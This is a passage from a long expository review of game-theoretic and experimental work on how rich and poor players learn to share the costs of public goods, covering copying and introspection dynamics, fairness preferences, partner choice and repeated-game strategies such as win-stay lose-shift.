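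Copying across classes keeps the poor giving because they mistake the benefits of being rich for the benefits of giving. Pacheco and Santos (2024) publish the copying formula and its settings in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*. If almost all groups succeed, a rich giver ends with 2.25 and a poor player who gives nothing ends with 0.625. Under the formula, the poor player copies the rich giver with a probability of 99%, although they would have kept more by not giving. When a rich player who gives nothing compares themselves with a poor giver, they copy them less than 1% of the time. With these settings, the influence runs almost entirely from rich to poor, which is hard to reconcile with a remark in the 2014 paper that the rich imitate the poor more often than the reverse. Under introspection dynamics, where people compare only their own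 options, the poor wouldn't confuse being rich with giving.

Pacheco and Santos also let the risk fall as more groups succeed. About 83% of the rich and 78% of the poor then give, and 84% of groups reach the target. Homophily does little harm until it is strong. If the classes copy only themselves, almost all the rich still give but only about 25% of the poor do. If a tenth of the poor always give, the number of poor givers rises from about 40 to about 135 out of 160, even though the poor still copy only each other.

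*Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (2025) finds that copying within one's own class can prevent catastrophe when the environment starts in a bad state. If the poor can afford to act, they may agree on their own course instead of following the rich.

These climate models can explain how giving begins, unlike the models of copying in Game B and in joint projects. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014), in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, studied the game without inequality. In an infinitely large population that makes no errors, giving dies out if too few people give at first. In a population of 50 in which people sometimes experiment, chance raises the number of givers past this threshold. If the risk is high, givers are in the majority most of the time, however many people gave at first.

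### The same game with the opposite result

In a similar game, Liu and Chen (2018) conclude in *Evolution of Public Cooperation in a Risky Society with Heterogeneous Assets* that unequal assets hinder cooperation. In most of their calculations, 70% of the players are poor. The rich own 2 units, and the poor own 1.8, 1 or 0.2. Groups of six succeed if at least three members give. As the gap widens, fewer of the poor give, and a larger range of starting points leads to nobody giving.

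Liu and Chen widen the gap between rich and poor by making the poor poorer. Average assets fall from 1.86 when the classes are nearly equal to 0.74 when they are furthest apart, so people in the most unequal society also have 60% less to lose on average. Vasconcelos and colleagues keep the average at 1 throughout. Liu and Chen also find that people give more when everyone's assets grow, so some of what they attribute to inequality may be due to poverty.

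The cost of giving also differs in Liu and Chen's model, where every giver pays the same amount. When the gap is widest, that amount is ten times as large a share of a poor player's assets as of a rich player's. Success depends on how many people give, not on how much they raise, so a rich giver can't make up for several poor ones. The model therefore assumes an equal-amounts rule and shows whether people can sustain it. In the better stable state at the widest gap, all the rich and most of the poor give. If four givers are needed instead of three, another stable state appears in which all the rich give and none of the poor do. If the risk is also cut from 50% to 20%, nobody gives. At the widest gap, a society that starts without giving stays that way, because nobody experiments.

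The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, because Vasconcelos and colleagues also find that inequality usually hurts cooperation when rich and poor each copy only their own class. Merhej, Santos and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk*, simulate people who learn only from their own rewards instead of copying others. They find that unequal wealth can reduce cooperation and that it makes the rich richer and the poor poorer over time.

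The poor carry the heavier burden in Game B and the lighter one in these climate games because, in both, the class with more to lose from failure gives more readily. Liu and Chen measure losses in money, so the rich have more to lose. The logarithmic version of Game B measures hardship, which is greater for the poor. A family that loses its only well may lose little money but be much worse off than a rich neighbour who can buy water. Separate learning therefore probably tends towards regressive giving for roads and wells, but it could tend towards progressive giving where failure mostly destroys property.

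### Choosing whom to give with

So far, people have had to work with whoever they met. If they can choose partners, a rich household that always gives too little may find that nobody wants to share a project with it. *Avoiding the Bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea in a game of conflict with no common pot. Two individuals want the same thing, and each either acts aggressively or gives way. If both are aggressive, the higher-ranked one wins a prize, f, between 0 and 1, and the other does badly. A shared custom, such as the host always giving way to the visitor, prevents fights.

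In the simulations, 20 individuals learn from experience. When they meet at random, the custom holds when f is below 0.4. Above that, top-ranked individuals do best by always being aggressive. At around 0.7 the custom breaks down, and the population splits into an upper half that is always aggressive and a lower half that always gives way. When individuals can also learn whom to visit, the custom survives among most of them at any f. At most about 20% of the population are bullies, and they receive few or no visitors. If rank depends on past winnings, isolated bullies lose their rank too, and long-term inequality disappears.

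The model has no giving rule that could be called regressive or progressive, but it does show that people can limit what the strong take from them by going elsewhere, without a meeting, a leader or a coalition. How much this protects them depends on what they would get elsewhere. In Game B, two poor households can reach the target by giving 12 each, which leaves each with 20. A poor household that works with a rich one under the equal-amounts rule also ends with 20, so it gains nothing by leaving. Two rich households that give 12 each end with 44 each, compared with 38 under the proportional rule. If everyone can choose partners freely, the rich leave the proportional rule, and only the equal-amounts rule keeps rich and poor together.

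In Game A, even a rule of giving equal amounts wouldn't keep rich households with poor partners if they could leave. Two rich households that give everything end with 120 each, while a rich household can get at most 95 with a poor partner. Being able to leave protects the poor from exploitation only by ensuring that they do no worse than they would among themselves, and it also limits how much anyone can ask of the rich. But neighbours who need the same road can't easily leave.

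Choosing partners of similar wealth can still help people start cooperating. In *Inequality as information*, Johnson and Smirnov (2018) simulate people who always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and who play with whoever's earnings are closest to their own. Cheats avoid the costs that cooperators pay, so earnings reflect how somebody has behaved, and cooperators find each other. This strategy can spread in a population of cheats and then resist them. Here wealth affects whom people work with, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues found harm when people copied only their own class. Wealth would be a less reliable sign of past behaviour if people had also inherited different amounts.

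*Cooperation and Coordination in Heterogeneous Populations with Interaction Diversity* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the mix of partners can shift the cost onto the strong. In its model, a strong player can complete a project alone and a weak player can't, and two givers split the cost equally. If strong players meet only weak ones and vice versa, the strong learn to pay for everything and the weak learn to pay nothing, which is the most progressive rule possible. This happens even if only a few of the strong give at first, because a project is worth its full cost to a strong player.

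The weak will give only if they often meet other weak players, who can't succeed without their help. Suppose a project costs 2 and is worth 4 to a strong player and 2.5 to a weak one. According to Guo and colleagues' equations, a society in which everyone gives is stable if between 40% and 75% of meetings are within a class. Below that range, the weak stop giving, and above it, some of the strong free ride on each other. But this society can't grow from a few givers. If 60% of meetings are within a class, two thirds of the weak must already be giving before the other weak players gain by giving too.

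### Telling it apart from the richest member's temptation

Regressive giving in a survey fits both this view and the argument that a rule lasts only if the richest member will keep it. The two explanations differ on whether the expected length of a relationship matters. In Game A, the rich player's gift can be at most 4 × δ times the poor player's, so people who expect to deal with each other for longer can keep a rule under which the rich give more. Households that copy past success don't consider how long the relationship will last. If settled villages share costs more nearly in proportion to income than villages where families come and go, that would support the argument about the richest member.

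Groups with equal incomes and visible markers would be a more direct test. In these groups, the temptation argument gives no reason for one side to give more, and equal gifts are the easiest rule to keep. But Cochran and O'Connor's simulations predict that many such groups will settle on one side giving more, and that which side it is will vary from group to group.

In a linear game, copying within classes would end all giving. If people keep giving to a project like Game A, that suggests they are responding to the threat of retaliation that Hauser and colleagues analyse, or have some other motive. In Game B, only the way people learn can favour one successful split over another.

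Income mobility wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that it makes sharing fairer. Mobility makes generous rules easier to keep, but households that move between classes also take their habits with them, which blurs the customs that separate learning creates.

Refunding all gifts after a failed round of Game B would not change the richest member's incentive to keep either rule, but it would change what rich households learn to give. If both classes again start evenly split, rich households average 40 when they give 12 and 38 when they give 18, so they now move toward giving 12. Poor households average 20 when they give 12 and 19 when they give 6, so they still move toward giving 12. A refund that seems to protect the poor would therefore lead the group to equal amounts.

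## The view that fairness comes before the learning

A fourth view of how giving rules arise is that nearly everyone who joins a shared project already has some idea of a fair share, which they may have picked up at home or at work, or perhaps inherited. Learning within the group then only determines which of these ideas the group acts on. The learning models so far instead begin with people who have no opinion about who should pay.

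The view builds on focal points, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work. Two people who have to meet in a city but have not agreed on a place may both think of the main railway station. Game B is a similar problem, except that the two players prefer different splits. All nine successful splits create the same surplus, so efficiency doesn't help them choose. Two people who can't talk have no particular reason to expect each other to choose a split of 17 and 7. But both can think of each giving 12, or each giving half their income, and can expect the other to think of it too.

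If this view is right, people should be drawn to the few splits that express a principle, and they should do badly when two principles lead to different splits.

### One game, five kinds of pair

Game B is one of five versions of a threshold game that Wang and colleagues tested on 558 participants, each of whom played only one version. Participants played 20 rounds with the same partner, and after each round both learned what the other had given. They then switched between the rich and poor roles and played another 20 rounds with a new partner. In every version, each player received 20 if the pair reached its target, and the pair was sure to reach it if both gave half of their income.

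In two versions the players had different incomes. In two others they had the same income, but one player's gifts counted two or three times as much towards the target, which the experimenters raised accordingly. The next table lists the richer or more productive player first.

| Version | Incomes | Rounds in which the pair reached the target | Average gifts | Average share of income given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
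| Full equality | 24 and 24 | 94.9% | 11.7 and 11.7 | 49% and 49% |
| Incomes 2 to 1 | 32 and 16 | 76.5% | 13.9 and 8.1 | 43% and 50% |
| Incomes 3 to 1 (Game B) | 36 and 12 | 77.3% | 14.0 and 7.3 | 39% and 61% |
| Productivity 2 to 1 | 24 and 24 | 88.6% | 11.6 and 11.3 | 48% and 47% |
| Productivity 3 to 1 | 24 and 24 | 94.2% | 11.8 and 11.6 | 49% and 48% |

If fairness comes before the learning, there is a simple explanation for why unequal incomes did much more damage than unequal productivity. When both players have 24, giving equal amounts and giving equal shares both mean giving 12. In Game B the two principles lead to different splits, so a pair will miss the target if the rich player aims for equal amounts and the poor player aims for equal shares. Wang and colleagues suggest the same explanation in their larger 2026 study.

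The size of the income gap made almost no difference to how often pairs succeeded. This also fits the view, because the two principles conflict as soon as incomes differ.

Other details of the experiment support the view less clearly. In most failures among unequal pairs, either the rich player alone or both players gave less than half of their income. The poor player alone did so in a clear minority. A rich player who thinks equal amounts are fair would behave like this, but so would one who is holding out for a better deal. Wang and colleagues also found that some players cut their gift after a success, most likely because they expected the partner to make up the difference, which looks more like bargaining than principle.

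The productive pairs provide better evidence because they gave up money. With a productivity of 3, one player can reach the target of 48 alone by giving 16, which leaves that player with 28 and the partner with 44, a total of 72. If both give 12, each ends with 32, a total of 64. Most pairs quickly settled on 12 each, giving up 8 units a round. Self-interest explains part of this, since the productive player prefers 32 to 28. But that player would also do better to give 16 than to see the project fail, and few partners exploited this by giving nothing, as someone who cared only about money could have done.

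At the end, the participants, who had by then played both roles, said what they thought each role should give. Clearly the most common answer was that both should give the same share of their income, and most people who named a principle named proportional giving. Their answers agreed more than their choices in the game had. About a quarter of the pairs with unequal incomes kept giving half of their income each, but a substantial number gave equal amounts, gave nothing or ended up somewhere in between. As a result, the rich gave a smaller share of their income than the poor on average.

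### The same learning from two starting points

Wang and colleagues then used the experiment to test the learning models. They treated each whole-number gift a player could afford as a strategy, so in Game B the rich have 37 strategies and the poor 13. To run replicator dynamics, they then only had to choose how common each strategy was at the start.

Modellers often don't know how common each strategy is at the start, so they assume that all are equally common. In Game B this leads to a population in which nobody gives. The average payoffs at the start, calculated here for the example, explain why. A rich player who gives 18 gets the reward only if the poor partner gives at least 6, which happens seven times in thirteen, and ends with 28.8 on average. A rich player who gives 24 secures the reward alone and ends with 32, while one who gives nothing keeps 36. A poor player who gives nothing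 ends with 19 on average, because 13 of the 37 rich strategies involve giving 24 or more, which secures the reward without the poor player's help. A poor player who gives all 12 ends with 13.5. Giving nothing is therefore the best strategy for both classes at the start, and it takes over.

The result is the same under full equality and with incomes of 2 to 1. When one player is more productive, the model predicts that this player will pay for everything and the other will give nothing, an outcome that real pairs avoided. Random starting mixtures did no better, and neither did three other learning processes, including introspection dynamics. Wang and colleagues also simulated players who could respond to their partner's last gift. These players reached the target more often but did not particularly favor equal amounts or equal shares.

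The researchers then changed the starting point from the even mixture to the frequencies of the amounts participants had given in the first round. They kept the payoffs and the learning rule the same.

| Version | Prediction from an even mixture | Prediction from the real first round |
|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 0 and 0 | 12 and 12 |
| Incomes 2 to 1 | 0 and 0 | 16 and 8 |
| Incomes 3 to 1 (Game B) | 0 and 0 | 18 and 6 |
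| Productivity 2 to 1 | 18 and 0 | 12 and 12 |
| Productivity 3 to 1 | 16 and 0 | 12 and 12 |

The predictions in the last column match the most common outcome of the final round in all five versions. The fit of the other learning processes also improved greatly.

An even mixture describes people poorly. It has as many rich players giving 31 as giving 18, although giving 31 for a reward of 20 is a loss. These gifts make free riding profitable for the poor, which lowers everyone's earnings. Once the mixture reflects what people really do, ordinary learning is enough to produce a proportional rule in Game B, whereas the calculation with rare mistakes favoured equal amounts or no giving at all.

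The starting point determines where several kinds of learning end up. The model's success is limited, though. It predicts a single outcome for each version, while real pairs with unequal incomes reached several. The first-round choices it starts from also come from the same people whose last-round choices it predicts. If many of them already gave 18 or 6 in the first round, the model only has to preserve this majority. It doesn't explain why they began there.

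### Is the explanation circular?

A critic can object that this view is circular, because it explains how people come to share a burden in proportion to income by assuming they already thought they should. The objection has some force against the evidence so far. The participants named equal shares as fair only after 40 rounds, when they may have approved of what they had got used to. A first-round gift of 18 doesn't prove a belief in fairness either, since half is a convenient number even for someone who doesn't care about fairness.

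The best way to test this view is to find out what people consider fair before they play, and then see whether it makes a difference. *The Role of Fairness Ideals in Coordination Failure and Success* (Baranski, Reuben and Riedl, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 188 participants in New York. Groups of four had to raise 60 to earn 30 each. In some groups everyone had an income of 30, and in others two members had 60 and two had 30. In a third version, incomes were equal but two members gained twice as much from success.

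Before playing, each participant acted as a "neutral uninvolved arbitrator" and decided what the members of another group should give. The experimenters picked one decision from each group and applied it to another group for real money. The participants also guessed what the others in their own group had decided, and earned money for correct guesses.

The game has 19,872 equilibria. In groups with equal incomes and benefits, 93% of participants chose one of them, a gift of 15 from everyone. With unequal incomes, 72% chose one of three splits:

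- Everyone gives 15, the equal-amounts rule.
- The rich give 20 and the poor 10, which is equal shares.
- The rich give 30 and the poor nothing, which leaves everyone with 60.

Participants leaned towards the principle that suited them. Those with low incomes wanted the two poor members to give 22% of the total, and those with high incomes wanted them to give 34%. The poor would give a third under equal shares and half under equal amounts, so even the rich did not favour equal amounts on average. But most of the disagreement was among people of the same class, who had the same interests, so self-interest explains only part of the disagreement.

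These opinions mattered in the 20 rounds that followed. In the first round, 73% of groups without any differences reached the target, compared with 31% of groups with unequal incomes. In the last ten rounds the figures were 81% and 58%. The groups recovered from failure about equally well, but unequal groups were worse at sustaining success, apparently because they seldom succeeded with a split that anybody considered fair.

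When a group with unequal incomes or benefits had reached one of the three fair splits, it was still there in the next round 91% of the time. Groups that had hit the target exactly with some other split did so again only 58% of the time. In neither case could any member earn more by changing alone, so a model in which people care only about money would not predict this difference. Individual participants were also more likely to repeat a gift when their group was at a fair split. This held when Baranski and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, which suggests the difference does not arise only because steadier people are more likely to find a fair split.

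This answers the charge of circularity for a particular group. The ideas came before the game, people acted on them, and they helped some outcomes to last. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that learning only selects among the ideas people bring. In unequal groups, most successful rounds followed none of the three principles, and while 55% of participants began by giving what they had prescribed for someone in their position, only 30% of gifts in the last ten rounds still matched. No unequal group that hit the target exactly with a split outside these principles moved to a fair one in the next round. People's ideas of fairness seem to determine what they give at first and which splits they stick to if they reach them, but in between they bargain and adjust.

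The reply also leaves open where the ideas came from. One possibility is that people evolved to care about fairness.

### Can it pay to care about fairness?

Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, people act on their preferences, but a preference spreads according to the material payoff it brings. Someone who dislikes unfair outcomes may turn down a profitable deal and still do better in the long run than someone who wants only money.

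*Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (Kim and Lee, 2023) models two players who bid in turn for parts of a pie without knowing how big it is. They get what they asked for if the pie is large enough, and nothing otherwise. Selfish players ask for too much and often end with nothing. Players who dislike unequal shares ask for less, fail less often and earn more, so their preference spreads. But this advantage depends on others knowing about the preference, and it disappears if players are even slightly unsure whether the other one is fair-minded.

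Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, look at a linear public goods game in which players can punish each other after seeing what everyone gave. For each unit by which somebody gave less than they did, players spend k units on punishing that person, and each unit spent costs the target 3. Suppose that in a group of four, one player gives one unit less than the others. The smaller pot hurts everybody equally, so the cheat gains 1 relative to the rest. The three others each spend k, which costs the cheat 9k and each punisher k. Relative to the others, the cheat therefore gains

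1 − 9k + k = 1 − 8k

If k is below one eighth, a player does better by cheating. Above that, a player does best by giving what the others are expected to give, whatever the amount.

According to Hetzer and Sornette, purely selfish players never punish enough to get past this point. Players who dislike doing worse than people who gave no more than they did punish harder, with k at one quarter, the median the researchers found in data from three experiments with students in Zurich and Boston. In their model, a single such player has a better than even chance of doing well among selfish ones, and once half the population is like this, the rest die out. The single player's success depends partly on the assumption that everyone has a minimum cost of living, which forces even selfish players to give something to the pot.

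This model has no rich or poor players, so it can't show that equal shares would evolve. If anything, it favours equal amounts, because punishment depends on how many units a player gives. Applied to Game B, this punishment would fall on a poor player who gives 6 while the rich player gives 18.

The companion simulation, *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* (2013), distinguishes a dislike of unequal profits from a dislike of profits out of line with effort. Suppose one partner contributes 70% to a project and the other 30%, and each receives 50 units. A person with the first dislike would not object, but a person with the second would if they had contributed the 70%. In the simulation, evolution favoured an aversion to getting less than one's effort deserves. Whether this aversion leads households to give equal shares of their income depends on whether a poor household's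 6 out of 12 counts as the same effort as a rich household's 18 out of 36, which the model does not address.

### Partners who can leave

Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, derive proportionality from the freedom to choose partners. They simulate 500 individuals, each of whom produces either 1 or 2 units of resources per unit of time spent working with a partner. When two individuals meet, one of them, chosen at random, proposes how to divide what they will produce, and the other can accept or leave. Those who gather more resources leave more offspring. At the start of the simulation, individuals keep everything when they propose the division and accept any offer when they don't.

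If it is easy to find another partner, offers rise until high producers get 66% of what they make with a low producer, and low producers get 33%. Two equals split in half. The numbers follow from what each individual could get elsewhere:

- Two high producers make 4 together, so a high producer can expect 2 from a partner of their own kind.
- Two low producers make 2 together, so a low producer can expect 1.
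- A mixed pair makes 3, just enough to give each of them what they could expect elsewhere.

A low producer who offers less than 2 loses the partner, and one who offers more gives away resources without gaining anything. The result held when productivity varied continuously and small neural networks made the decisions, and also when individuals differed in how long they worked.

The evolved preference is a proportional rule about what people receive, under which those who put in more should get more. A contribution norm concerns what people put in when everyone gets the same benefit. In Game B each player receives 20, so reward matches contribution only if both contribute the same amount, 12 each. The evolved preference therefore favours the equal-amounts rule, under which the poor player gives everything. This agrees with the earlier calculation that only the equal-amounts rule keeps rich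 and poor together when the rich can team up with each other.

Debove and colleagues offer a possible way around this. In their account, evolution has given people a way of processing information, but people can disagree about which information to use. Villagers might count a day's earnings from each household as equal contributions, so that each household gives the same share of its income. But the model gives no reason to count this way. High producers do well in the model because they could earn more elsewhere, and a rich household could make the same claim.

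The mechanism also requires that people can easily leave a partner. When finding a new one takes a long time, whoever divides the product keeps most of it, and offers never rise to a proportional share. *Free to choose*, a 2022 study of the theory behind the model, contrasts choosing a partner with controlling one by answering good and bad behaviour in kind. Neighbours who share a road mostly have to rely on control, so partner choice could have shaped their sense of fairness only through other dealings, such as hunting or trade.

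Partner choice can also put altruists at a disadvantage. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that a rival type can arrange to meet its own kind and cooperate more efficiently than altruists do. The types that prevail combine selfishness with a concern for efficiency, and they can also achieve a fair division. Here, too, fairness is about how partners divide what they gain.

### Doing what everyone should do

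The most general result comes from Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*. They allow almost any preference to compete, including altruism, dislike of inequality and plain selfishness, and assume that nobody can see what others prefer. People meet in pairs, possibly with a tendency for like to meet like. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from doing x when the partner does y. The preference that evolution favours is

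u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the person would get if the partner did the same thing, a version of Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Alger and Weibull call the weight κ, which lies between 0 and 1, the degree of morality.

κ evolves to equal the index of assortativity, σ, which measures how much more likely a rare type is to meet its own kind than it would be by chance. For siblings, σ is one half. To see why κ equals σ, suppose a few newcomers do y in a population that does x. They meet each other with probability σ and residents otherwise, so they earn (1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y). Residents with κ = σ already maximise this expression, so the newcomers can't earn more than the residents. If people meet at random, σ is 0 and only selfishness survives.

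The theory covers unequal roles only if everyone is equally likely to end up in either, so preferences evolve as if nobody knew whether they would be rich or poor. Under this assumption, the formula applies to both games. In Game A, giving one more unit costs the giver 0.2 but would bring the pair 0.6 if everyone gave it. A player gives everything if κ is above one quarter and nothing if it is below. Siblings would therefore give everything, which is a proportional rule, but they would do so because it creates the most money, since their preference includes no idea of a fair share.

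In Game B all nine successful splits create the same total, so the moral part of the preference doesn't favour any of them if money counts equally for everyone. If money counts for more when people have little, as with logarithmic utility, a player with κ = 1 would want a steeply progressive split in which the rich player pays all 24 and both end up with 32. This result also assumes that each player had an equal chance of being rich, which a family that has been poor for generations has never had.

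So evolution may well have given people some concern for fairness, and each of these theories explains part of it. Depending on the model and the game, they point to equal amounts, reward by output, or whatever creates the most for the pair, but none leads to equal shares of income as such.

### Rules of thumb from other games

Wang and colleagues suggest a more modest explanation for what their participants did in the first round. People meet many kinds of coordination game and develop simple rules of thumb that work reasonably well across all of them. In the laboratory, they apply these rules to a game they have never seen.

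People can easily pick up the equal-shares rule, under which everyone gives in the same proportion to their means, from existing institutions. Baranski and colleagues point out that NATO members agreed on a military spending target of 2% of national income, raised to 5% in 2025, and that members of the World Trade Organization pay according to their share of world trade. People who pay income tax meet the same idea every month.

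This avoids the circularity, since the learning that produced the idea took place in other groups and other games. It also means the experiments can show less about rules that nobody imposes. If students favour equal shares because a government has taught them to think in percentages, their behaviour in the laboratory shows how an imposed rule spreads to new situations. Debove and colleagues mention some evidence for deeper roots, such as 12-month-old infants who react to unfair treatment and children who reject unfair conventional rules. But this evidence concerns how people should be treated and rewarded, not whether the rich should pay more for something shared, such as a road.

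Repeating the first round of Game B in villages with different customs would help separate these origins. If the rule of thumb comes from everyday life, people used to giving the same amount from each household should start at 12 and 12, and people used to paying by income should start closer to 18 and 6. If both groups began with equal shares, custom could not be the source.

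## Whether learning reaches the rules that repetition allows

People may be able to sustain a giving rule and still never arrive at it. The argument about the richest member is almost entirely about whether a rule can be sustained. Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado, for example, focus on the efficient arrangement among all those a group could sustain. But people who start by giving nothing must first reach such a rule. To see whether ordinary learning can get them there, researchers simulate unequal players who begin with arbitrary habits and keep trying to do better.

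### Learning from what might have been

In most of these simulations the players learn by introspection dynamics. One learning step goes as follows:

1. The computer picks one player at random.
2. That player picks another strategy at random from those available to them.
3. The player works out what it would have earned if everyone else had behaved according to the same strategies as before.
4. The player switches to it with probability

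ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × payoff gain))

The payoff gain is what the alternative would have earned minus what the current strategy earned. The strength of selection, s, sets how much this gain affects a player's choice. If s is 0.1 per unit of money, a player adopts an alternative that earns 15 more with a probability of 82%, one that earns the same with 50%, and one that earns 15 less with 18%. When s is large, players almost never adopt an alternative that earns less.

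Players don't look at each other's payoffs in these steps. Couto and colleagues (2022), in *Introspection dynamics*, explain why this matters when players are unequal. Copying may be impossible, as when a poor player in Game B who owns 12 units sees a rich one give 18. It may also be a bad idea. A rich player in Game A who gives nothing while the poor partner gives everything ends with 95, but 75 of that is what they started with, and the poor player wouldn't end with 95 by giving nothing.

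In a repeated game, people may not know what to copy. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) points out that a player may be unable to infer another's conditional strategy from their behaviour. A neighbour who has paid for the road every year may be following the grim strategy or may pay whatever happens, and the two look the same until somebody fails to pay. Introspection has a similar problem, because a player who wonders what another strategy would have earned has to know how the partner would have responded to it, which the simulations supply.

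If Game A lasts only one round, introspection ends most giving, and the rich player gives less often than the poor player. *Introspection Dynamics in Asymmetric Multiplayer Games* (Couto and Pal, 2023) shows that in linear public goods games each player's long-run behaviour depends only on their own cost of giving. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) extends the formula to players who sometimes change their minds at random. If there are no random changes and players must give everything or nothing, the rich player, whose cost of giving is 15, gives with probability 1/(1 + exp(15s)), and the poor player, whose cost is 5, gives with probability 1/(1 + exp(5s)). At s = 0.1 the rich player gives 18% of the time and the poor player 38%.

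On average, the rich player gives 18% of their income and the poor player 38%. Giving is regressive, although neither player is responding to the other and both would do better to give nothing. The poor player gives a larger share because they have less to lose from a careless choice. With a larger s, both stop giving.

### What one mistake does

Giving can last in Game A only if the players respond to each other. Hauser and colleagues let their players base each choice on what happened in the previous round. In the simplest version, each player gives their whole income or nothing, so a round has four possible outcomes. A strategy specifies whether to give after each outcome, so there are 16 strategies. Players also do the opposite of what they intended in 5% of their choices.

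These mistakes ruin the grim strategy, because after one slip the players resume giving only if both give by mistake in the same round. Tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last choice, does a little better, but a single slip leads the players to take turns withholding.

Win-stay lose-shift recovers quickly from mistakes. Players who use it repeat their last choice after a good outcome and change it after a bad one. Suppose both players in Game A are giving everything and the poor player gives nothing by mistake. The poor player ends with 85, a good outcome, and so gives nothing again. The rich player ends with 60, a bad outcome, and stops giving. In the next round neither gives, both do badly, and both change back to giving.

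The table shows how often both players give in a very long game. The figures follow from the 5% error rate and don't depend on incomes.

| Strategy both players use | After one player slips | Rounds in which both give |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | Giving ends | 2.5% |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns to withhold | 25% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Giving resumes after two rounds | 82% |

In the simulations, tit-for-tat is the strategy most likely to move a pair away from never giving. A player who tries it loses little against a partner who gives nothing, and it rewards a partner who starts giving. Players then soon switch to win-stay lose-shift, and giving evolves where that strategy is an equilibrium.

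Win-stay lose-shift isn't an equilibrium in Game A, because its punishment is too mild for the rich player. Someone who withholds from a partner using this rule loses the partner's gift for only one round. A rich player who never gives gets 95 and 75 in alternate rounds, an average of 85, while one who always gives gets 80. The next table shows the same comparison for the five settings that Hauser and colleagues simulated, using the player who is more tempted to withhold in each. The payoffs assume that players make no mistakes, and the last column gives the simulation results.

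| Incomes and productivities | Always gives | Never gives, partner uses win-stay lose-shift | Does giving evolve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50, both 1.6 | 80 | 70 | Yes |
| 75 and 25, both 1.6 (Game A) | 80 | 85 | No |
| 50 and 50, 1.9 and 1.3 | 80 | 73.8 | Yes |
| 75 with 1.9, 25 with 1.3 | 87.5 | 83.1 | Yes |
| 75 with 1.3, 25 with 1.9 | 72.5 | 86.9 | No |

In the two failures, players mostly end up with strategies that involve withholding from the partner. The order of the five settings stayed the same when Hauser and colleagues varied the length of the game, the strength of selection and the error rate. Extreme inequality prevented giving everywhere, including in groups of three.

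Learning therefore stops well short of what repetition allows. When both players have a productivity of 1.6, a sufficiently patient pair could sustain full giving until one of them had 80% of the income, but win-stay lose-shift holds only until one has two thirds. In Game A one player has 75%, so the players could sustain full giving but don't learn to.

Players in these simulations always have some chance of accepting a worse alternative, so even a pair at an equilibrium eventually leaves it. The results describe how much of the time a pair spends giving, much as stochastic stability does when mistakes are very rare.

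### A few mistakes are better than none

Hübner and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation over a wide range of error rates. When both players had a productivity of 1.6, equal incomes produced the highest payoffs, and payoffs peaked at an error rate of 1.9%. Higher error rates made conditional strategies unstable, and lower ones also reduced payoffs.

The harm comes from players who start giving unconditionally. If nobody makes mistakes, a player who always gives earns as much against a win-stay lose-shift partner as one who also uses that strategy. The switching formula then gives a 50% chance of changing to unconditional giving, after which the partner can earn more by not giving. If players occasionally make mistakes, a partner who withholds by accident and still receives will keep withholding, so the player who always gives earns less and goes back to responding to what the partner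 does.

Even under good conditions, learning leaves much of the possible gain unused. In one three-player example, the productivities are 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, and incomes add up to 1. The best income split in the simulations was 0.65, 0.35 and 0. With that split, full giving would bring a total payoff of 2.28. The players' total payoff averaged 1.729, which captured about 57% of the available surplus.

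When two players had productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the best split gave the more productive one 79% of the income, somewhat more than under the split that makes full giving easiest to sustain. Players who made many mistakes or cared little about payoff differences did better with a split closer to that one. At the split that would in theory create the most money, win-stay lose-shift was no longer stable.

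### The rules that players can choose from

When players can give only everything or nothing, the only rule under which both give is that each gives everything, which is the most demanding proportional rule. The simulations therefore test whether full giving evolves, and it seldom competes with other rules in them.

Hauser and colleagues also ran versions in which players could give halves or thirds of their income. The version with thirds includes the equal-amounts rule, since a third of 75 is 25. But they report how much players gave in total, not which combinations they settled on. With three levels of giving, 19,683 strategies respond to the last round, and with four levels, about 4.3 billion do. A player who samples at random would therefore rarely come across any particular rule, and the shortest runs had two million learning steps.

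A short calculation suggests what would happen if rules with smaller gifts had a fair chance. Suppose that both players in Game A use win-stay lose-shift with some agreed pair of gifts. A rich player who withholds saves 0.2 of their gift now and loses one round of the arrangement. This doesn't pay if

rich gift ≤ 4δ/(1 + δ) × poor gift

Under the grim strategy, the rich player's gift could be at most 4δ times the poor player's. Forgiveness roughly halves that limit when the players are patient. The equal-amounts rule needs a δ of at least 0.33, and gifts of 30 and 20 need at least 0.6. Gifts of 50 and 25 would hold only if the game never ended. A proportional rule fails at every δ, whatever share of income it sets, because the rich player must give three times as much as the poor player. Pairs who learned this way could reach regressive rules, but not rules under which both give the same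 share of income.

A somewhat harsher strategy would change that. At δ = 0.9, a rich player gains nothing by cheating on full giving if both players then stop giving for four rounds before starting again. Players who remember only the last round can't keep track of a four-round pause. Hauser and colleagues also simulated players with longer memories, who could have learned to punish for longer. The pattern stayed the same, with slightly less giving overall. The obstacle in Game A may be that learners seldom find a suitable strategy, even though one exists.

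### How sure the rich player has to be

A player who has found a good strategy still has to expect the partner to play along. Suppose a player in Game A must choose between the grim strategy and never giving, and isn't sure which of the two the partner has chosen. Compared with never giving, the grim strategy costs the player 0.2 of their own gift in the first round, whatever the partner does. If the partner also keeps the rule, the player then gains the rule's net benefit in every later round. The grim strategy is the better choice if the player's confidence that the partner will keep the rule is at least

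(1 − a) × own gift × (1 − δ) / (δ × net gain per round)

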